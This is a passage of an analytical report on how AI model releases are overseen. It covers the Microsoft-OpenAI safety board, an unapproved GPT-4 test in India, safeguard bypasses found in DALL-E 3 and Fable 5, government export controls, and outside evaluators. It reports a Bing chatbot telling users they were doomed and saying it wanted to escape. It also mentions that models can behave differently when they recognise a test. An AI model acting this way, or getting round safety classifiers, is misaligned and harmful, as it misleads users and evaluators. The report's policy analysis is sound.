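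A review included finding out what the model could do. Staff prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes with the help of outside evaluators. The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each of its products separately, because filters and other safeguards in a product can change the risks.

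Microsoft had other ways to learn about OpenAI's work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Nadella also said Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that he had wanted to protect its investment.

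The companies have not published the thresholds, the board's membership or its votes, and it is unclear whether the board's decisions bound either company. They also have not disclosed any case in which the board rejected or delayed a model, which could mean that the models it approved were all sound or that it was unable to refuse any.

The board's starting date is uncertain because a Microsoft spokesman said in 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release based on GPT-4. Public evidence does not show whether the board still exists. Microsoft's description of it is three years old, and the companies have rewritten their partnership twice since then. Witnesses at the 2026 trial gave new testimony about safety reviews, but their testimony concerned events in 2023.

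### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the Indian test in a June 2024 New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. Some OpenAI employees believed a new version of Bing on trial in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft never got the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. His account was second-hand, but he had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million of OpenAI equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

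Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the story. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval.

OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate board that governed the whole company, learned of the test by accident. An employee told one of them about it after a board meeting, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) names the director as Tasha McCauley.

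Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, based its account on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, in which the researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam reports that after the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The outlet doesn't quote Microsoft's statement, so it is unclear whether the company also accepted that the test lacked approval.

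Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", and a spokesman could have confused the old tests with the new one. But Microsoft took 22 months to correct the denial, and did so only after a magazine had investigated.

Microsoft had also overlooked warnings from its testers. The chatbot told one user in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should fix the bot or remove it. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, said there had been no complaints of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some. The complaints suggest that Microsoft could have discovered the behaviour before it launched the new Bing in February 2023, although they don't establish which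 model was at fault, because Microsoft was also testing older ones.

Within weeks of that launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Microsoft said in March that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft limited the length of conversations to stop them drifting.

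The accounts disagree about what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam says both that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that its leaders did not know about it. Thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the Journal's reporting, says Altman allowed the test to go ahead. Some of the confusion may come from a separate warning. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites an earlier Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about adding the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing.

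### What two interested companies could enforce

In India, Microsoft, the cloud partner, avoided review. It already had the model and the computers to run it, so it could begin a test without the board's permission. OpenAI could have complained publicly or tried to withhold its next model, but it depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in it in 2023. Nobody has shown that the investment kept the board quiet, but OpenAI's representatives had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel, and Microsoft's representatives would have had to stop their own employer.

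In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Windows Central identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and says OpenAI's top lawyer had also contradicted Altman's account.

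An updated model might not need a full new review. Even thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, thought that skipping the board was "not crazy" in this case. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if that person is the executive who wants to launch it, they can avoid a review without a board vote.

OpenAI's directors came closest to an independent check, because they owed a duty to the organisation's charitable mission and could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, after a series of complaints about his honesty. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds said they would accept, and the directors reinstated Altman within five days. McCauley resigned from the board and later testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

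The dispute was about much more than safety reviews, and many employees wanted Altman back for their own reasons. Even so, the directors' strongest sanction failed once the largest investor and much of the staff opposed it.

A board whose members all have a stake in the outcome can enforce its rules when one party would be harmed by the other's breach and is able to object. OpenAI had some reason to object to a careless Bing launch, since it could damage the reputation of OpenAI's own technology, and its reported warning shows that the two companies did not always want the same thing. But when both want a launch, neither has much reason to insist on a review. The board may still have improved safety, because engineers who have to document a model's risks will find some they can fix, but it had no known way to make either company delay a launch.

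OpenAI could have kept each new model encrypted until the board signed an approval. That would have prevented unapproved tests, but both companies could still have agreed to approve a dangerous model. To prevent that, the board would have needed a member who had no stake in either company and had the right to tell outsiders about it.

### An engineer's warning about an image generator

Microsoft employees could also find faults that the formal reviews had missed. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported that he had found a way around some safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He received no answer that satisfied him, and on 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's directors to withdraw DALL-E 3.

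Jones said that his manager soon told him Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately. He deleted it, and said that the department never explained why, although he asked repeatedly. In January 2024 he described the episode in a letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

Microsoft replied that it had recommended its internal channels so it could check his concerns before he made them public. It said a senior manager had passed his report to OpenAI, and that its own teams had found the technique did not bypass the filters in any of Microsoft's image generators. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

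Companies often ask researchers to report a security flaw privately, so that attackers cannot use it before it is fixed. This is a good reason to keep the details of a working technique secret, but a weaker reason to delete a letter if Microsoft had already concluded by 14 December that the technique it discussed didn't work. Neither company published its tests, so outsiders could not settle the disagreement.

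Jones's next complaint was easier to check because it did not depend on a special technique. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the head of the Federal Trade Commission about Copilot Designer, the new name for Microsoft's image generator. He said ordinary prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and images of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to change the app's age rating. CNBC, which broke the story, reproduced such images.

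Two days later CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool also warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. But the tool remained available, and the prompt "car accident" still produced violent scenes, so Microsoft had apparently blocked particular words without fixing the underlying fault.

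The timing suggests that Microsoft responded faster to publicity than to Jones's internal reports, although engineers may already have been working on the changes. The case is weaker evidence that Microsoft was protecting OpenAI, because the generator was Microsoft's own product and the company would have had reason to dislike the letter even without a stake in OpenAI. Jones kept his job while he complained, but a less confident employee might have stopped after the legal department called.

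### Microsoft's caution with Grok 4

Microsoft was openly more careful with a model from Musk's xAI. In July 2025, days before xAI introduced Grok 4, xAI's Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. Microsoft spent that month testing Grok 4 for Azure AI Foundry, its platform for selling models to businesses. A source described some early results as "very ugly", according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Microsoft prepared a private preview for a small number of customers instead of a full launch, although it usually offers OpenAI's new models on Azure as soon as OpenAI releases them.

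Grok's behaviour is a likelier explanation for the contrast than favouritism towards OpenAI, in which Microsoft owned a large stake. Microsoft had no known stake in DeepSeek or xAI, yet it had moved quickly with models from both. Earlier in 2025, Nadella had hurried DeepSeek's R1 model onto the platform and pushed to have xAI's Grok 3 ready for a conference in May, where Musk appeared with him despite suing Microsoft. Microsoft's treatment of xAI changed between May and July without any apparent change in its financial interest.

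Microsoft's same-day launches of OpenAI models may reflect earlier access rather than a lower standard. Microsoft works with OpenAI long before a release, so it can finish its tests by launch day, but it was still testing Grok 4 after xAI had announced the model.

Even if Microsoft treated all developers equally, a single restricted model would probably come from a developer in which it had no stake. Suppose 90 of the 100 models on a platform came from such developers, and the platform's owner restricted 10 models under one standard. If faults were equally common in both groups, about nine of the restricted models would come from developers in which the owner had no stake. These figures are illustrative, but large platforms do sell models from many companies.

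To find out whether Microsoft is stricter with developers it doesn't own, a researcher would need its test results for many models, including OpenAI's, and its decision on each. If Microsoft regularly restricted other companies' models but launched OpenAI models with equally serious faults, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. Microsoft has not published the Grok 4 results, and it declined to give The Verge an on-the-record statement about its plans for the model.

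## Amazon's warning and the order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around a safeguard on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. A day later the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon's cloud business offered the model to its customers (AWS, 2026). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations could use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and block the answers.

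Within two days Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard and obtained information that they thought could help a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others on Friday morning to discuss the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary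 Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

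Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Whether the government asked Amazon

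A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. But two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the flaw on a scheduled call about something else, and that officials then encouraged him to speak to Bessent. Amazon's public statement that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks is consistent with the first account but doesn't confirm it.

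Both accounts could be partly true if officials had asked Amazon for its general opinion of the model before Jassy's call. Whether officials approached Amazon first matters because the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models. Officials who sought out faults in the product of a company they disfavoured would deserve more suspicion than officials who received an unexpected warning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request.

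At least five other companies contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround. Their warnings strengthened the case for acting if they found it independently, but added no evidence if they were repeating what they had heard from Amazon. Neither outlet named the companies.

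### What officials told Anthropic, and what it offered

White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the order after he declined. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's first position as "this is not a real issue".

People close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. They said officials demanded that it remove the models within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was easy to reach. Officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request.

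Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. But the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it had to guess whether the report was the government's whole case. Amodei argued in Friday's calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials may have heard this as a refusal, while Amodei thought he was clearing up a misunderstanding.

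The two sides also disagreed about the original release. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the 2 June executive order on voluntary early access. The order was only a week old when Fable 5 came out, and the agencies had not yet built the testing framework it called for. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company said only that officials had received several notices and had not objected.

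### How serious the flaw was

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" of the danger. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. That would have been alarming, because Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 unsuitable for general release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reasonably concludes that if people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the model might pose a risk serious enough to justify government intervention.

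Anthropic denied that the bypass reached those abilities. It found in tests that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence of what the bypass might have produced if pushed further. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in the answer.

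Katie Moussouris, founder of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, also read the research paper. She disclosed in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Moussouris thought the paper showed the model doing ordinary defensive work, and she called the order "heavy-handed and hasty".

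Moussouris's opinion deserves weight because she had read the evidence and has long handled reports of software flaws. She was also criticising the Commerce Department, which she advises as a member of a technical committee. However, one party to the dispute had chosen her. Dozens of security practitioners quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* agreed with her about the order, but she acknowledged that colleagues who shared her concern had not yet read the paper. They could judge whether the order would hurt defenders, but not what Amazon had found.

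Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic later trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, so her first prediction was too pessimistic. But she was right about the loss of usefulness, because the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

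The public evidence favours a minor flaw, although the NSA's analysis could change that assessment if the government released it.

### Why the government acted

Security agencies already distrusted Anthropic when Amazon gave its warning. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

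Officials therefore had a security concern that did not depend on Amazon's report. Semafor's sources also said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan noted that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Other explanations are more personal. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had been arrogant and hard to talk to, and one source thought the dispute might end with "an attitude fix". CEPA, a think tank, saw a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time Anthropic turned down a government request. Sacks and a White House official denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

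The order's legal basis was also odd. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. He did not identify any such use. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the model itself.

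A weak legal basis leaves outsiders without an explanation that would help them tell a security decision from a punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. The weak basis does not prove a bad motive, because officials in a hurry may use whatever power is available.

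### What Amazon's report says about investors

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sold Fable 5. Its warning shows that a large investor can report a fault in its partner's product to an authority with the power to act. Microsoft is not known to have done this with an OpenAI model.

It is much harder to say why Amazon gave the warning, because security concerns and commercial rivalry would both have led it to do so. Amazon's systems run a large part of the internet, and a dangerous hacking tool could hurt its customers. But Amazon also develops models that compete with Anthropic's and has a large investment deal with OpenAI, so it could recover some of what it lost when Fable 5 went offline.

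Some details suggest the warning was sincere. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other developers. AWS's security chief said in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards. However, Herrera and Nolan thought Jassy almost certainly knew about the administration's hostility to Anthropic, though they could not establish whether he expected the export controls. If Amazon tests OpenAI's models just as hard and reports what it finds, that would be stronger evidence of sincerity than anything known about this one call.

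The outcome may also discourage other partners from reporting problems. Because of its report, Amazon could not use or sell a major product for almost three weeks, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". Partners will be more willing to report a problem if they expect a repair than if they expect a worldwide shutdown.

### Where oversight worked and where it failed

Access was the strongest step in the oversight. Amazon could test Fable 5 because it sold the model, and CEPA notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed it before release. Testing also worked, in the sense that Amazon found something after only days. Anthropic, the governments and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, though they may have seen similar behaviour and thought it harmless.

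The assessment of the result was much weaker. Officials decided in about a day that the bypass threatened national security, with no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Almost nothing was published. Amazon did not release its paper, the government did not release the NSA's analysis, and the public learned the terms of Lutnick's letter from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. In the last step, the government acted more forcefully than the published evidence could justify.

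CAISI's tests before the shutdown seem to have had little influence on the order, although Transformer reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. CAISI's later tests apparently had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as insufficient, which led to further fixes. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

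These statements are compatible, since a strong safeguard can still have a gap worth closing, but each suited the side that made it. The official used CAISI's work to show that the government had been right to insist on changes, and Anthropic used it to show that the original product was sound. CAISI could not publish its own account because of the reported halt to its publications. If its staff did think that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the public heard the most important technical evidence against the order only from Anthropic.

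### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the offices of Cairncross and of the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had not previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

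OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI said publicly that this was not its preferred way to release models. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

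| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage when the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reported reason | A specific bypass of a safeguard, plus distrust over foreign access to Mythos | General security concerns, with no specific flaw made public |
| Developer's assessment of the risk | Minor bypass of a model with very strong hacking abilities | Below OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold |
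| Legal tool | Export-control order with criminal and civil penalties | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Time until general release | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the limited release |
| Relations with the administration | In court over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Pentagon supplier; Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June |

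Several of these differences could justify different treatment. Fable 5 was already in public use, so waiting carried a risk that did not arise with an unreleased model. OpenAI also accepted the government's request, while Anthropic kept its models online after officials asked it to withdraw them. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is evidence that good relations with the administration did not exempt a developer from scrutiny.

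OpenAI's consent is hard to interpret, though, because it had just seen the government force its main rival's best models offline and may have agreed partly to avoid the same outcome. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios it had created "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not defy the White House.

The administration's technical explanation for singling out Anthropic is also open to question. An official said other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Yet GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than the earlier version of Mythos on the hardest cyber tasks in AISI's published results. One set of tasks is not enough to determine which model is more dangerous, and Mythos 5 was newer than the version tested. But the official's claim needed published test results to support it.

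The government clearly treated Anthropic more harshly in its manner and choice of legal tool. The flaw alone does not easily explain the 90-minute deadline and the lack of written evidence, especially since officials then spent more than two weeks negotiating over the flaw. No one has proven that hostility to the company was the cause, because officials were also worried about foreign access to Mythos, and nobody outside the government has seen how it tested the two developers' models.

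Officials were inconsistent about whether they were approving models. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, a White House official told Axios that for GPT-5.6 "no such permission is required or granted".

### What a fair procedure would have recorded

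Anthropic supported government power over releases in principle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

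Such a process would start with a file of evidence. For Fable 5, it would have contained Amazon's paper, the NSA's analysis, CAISI's earlier results and a test of the same bypass on comparable models. Officials could have shown Anthropic the dangerous details while keeping them from the public. The file would also have recorded who asked Amazon for its opinion and what financial interests Amazon had in Anthropic and its rivals.

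Officials would then have needed a standard for severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first measure, while on the claim reported by Fox Business, it would score near the top on the first two. The standard would have shown officials which tests to run, though it would not have ended the disagreement. It would also apply to the models of the companies drafting it, so the government would need to set the final version.

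A written exchange would have settled whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Officials would have stated the problem and the remedy they wanted, and Anthropic would have replied by a deadline. A day would have been enough for a useful answer, since the company already had Amazon's findings. In a real emergency, such as an attack in progress, a government may have to suspend a model before hearing from its developer. The suspension could last a few days, and the government would then have to justify any extension.

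Lutnick also owed Anthropic an explanation for the order. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for its factual basis, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested answers by 26 June. On that day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" and adequate safeguards against the model reaching the wrong users. He also noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases, which is a reason to trust the company more but does not make an existing model any safer.

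Finally, Anthropic needed a quick appeal to someone who had not taken part in the decision. It could have sued, but courts are slow. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic instead negotiated with the officials who had imposed the order, and promised them earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments may improve testing, but a company that bargains for the return of its main product is in a poor position to refuse. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because the government had only made a request.

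## Who chooses, pays and admits outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the leaders of major AI companies and presented a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, how much they could see or who they would report to.

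### Why developers and governments turn to outsiders

A developer's claim that its own model is safe is hard to believe, but the developer can't publish all its evidence because some would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators see the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders can also supply independent methods and extra expertise.

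Governments have another reason to use outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors should do some of the work under public supervision. CAISI's experience supports this, because White House officials could reportedly stop its reports with an instruction that they could not have given to a private nonprofit.

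But a developer can also influence a private evaluation by choosing an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, paying it, limiting what it sees or editing its report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

A legal duty to hire an auditor does not remove this influence, because the developer still does the hiring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois now requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's rules.

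### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements affect honesty comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in air and water. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000,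 so some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
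- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, lower.

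Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

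A research summary by Duflo and colleagues shows that the old reports were of little use. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent did. In every 100 plants, even if all 7 that auditors reported were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 with clean reports. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

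The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another, because re-measurement alone would do little if an auditor still had to please plants to win work, and a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing the auditor. Non-experimental evidence suggested that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement.

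### What carries over to AI

The easiest parts to copy are having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator and pay for the work. Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and far fewer can test for a particular danger such as biological weapons. A neutral body might have only two or three qualified teams to choose from.

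Re-testing is harder still because AI evaluators have no agreed measures, whereas Gujarat's auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so two honest teams can disagree. A second team could still repeat tests with clear scores, such as how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, if the developer kept the same version of the model available. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky where nobody knows the right answer, because they could earn more by predicting the second team's conclusions.

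A larger share of the work would also have to be re-tested. If each plant's readings have a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants has an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who softens two reports a year has only a 36 per cent chance. Re-testing half of all reports would raise that to 75 per cent, making silence riskier under the decision rule given earlier.

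Gujarat's auditors could get into the plants because any plant that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, although about 30 per cent still filed none each year. The regulator also approved the new system and took part in the study, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. A frontier developer, by contrast, can usually turn an evaluator away. The dirtiest plants also had reason to fear the regulator, but an evaluator's findings about an AI model may not reach anyone with the power to act on them.

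### Four working days with an OpenAI model

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine the Astra model over five business days before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. According to AEF-1, the industry standard SecureBio used for its disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described the Bing test in India, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refused to work on such terms, the public would learn nothing from that evaluator, and the developer could invite someone less demanding.

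A short test resembles Gujarat's underpriced audits because the evaluator lacks the time or money to do the work properly. SecureBio, unlike those auditors, told readers about this limitation. There is no evidence that OpenAI shortened the test to avoid a bad result, and a rushed launch would also explain it. Either way, a clean result after four days of testing should reassure readers less than one after twenty.

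### METR's ties and Anthropic's redactions

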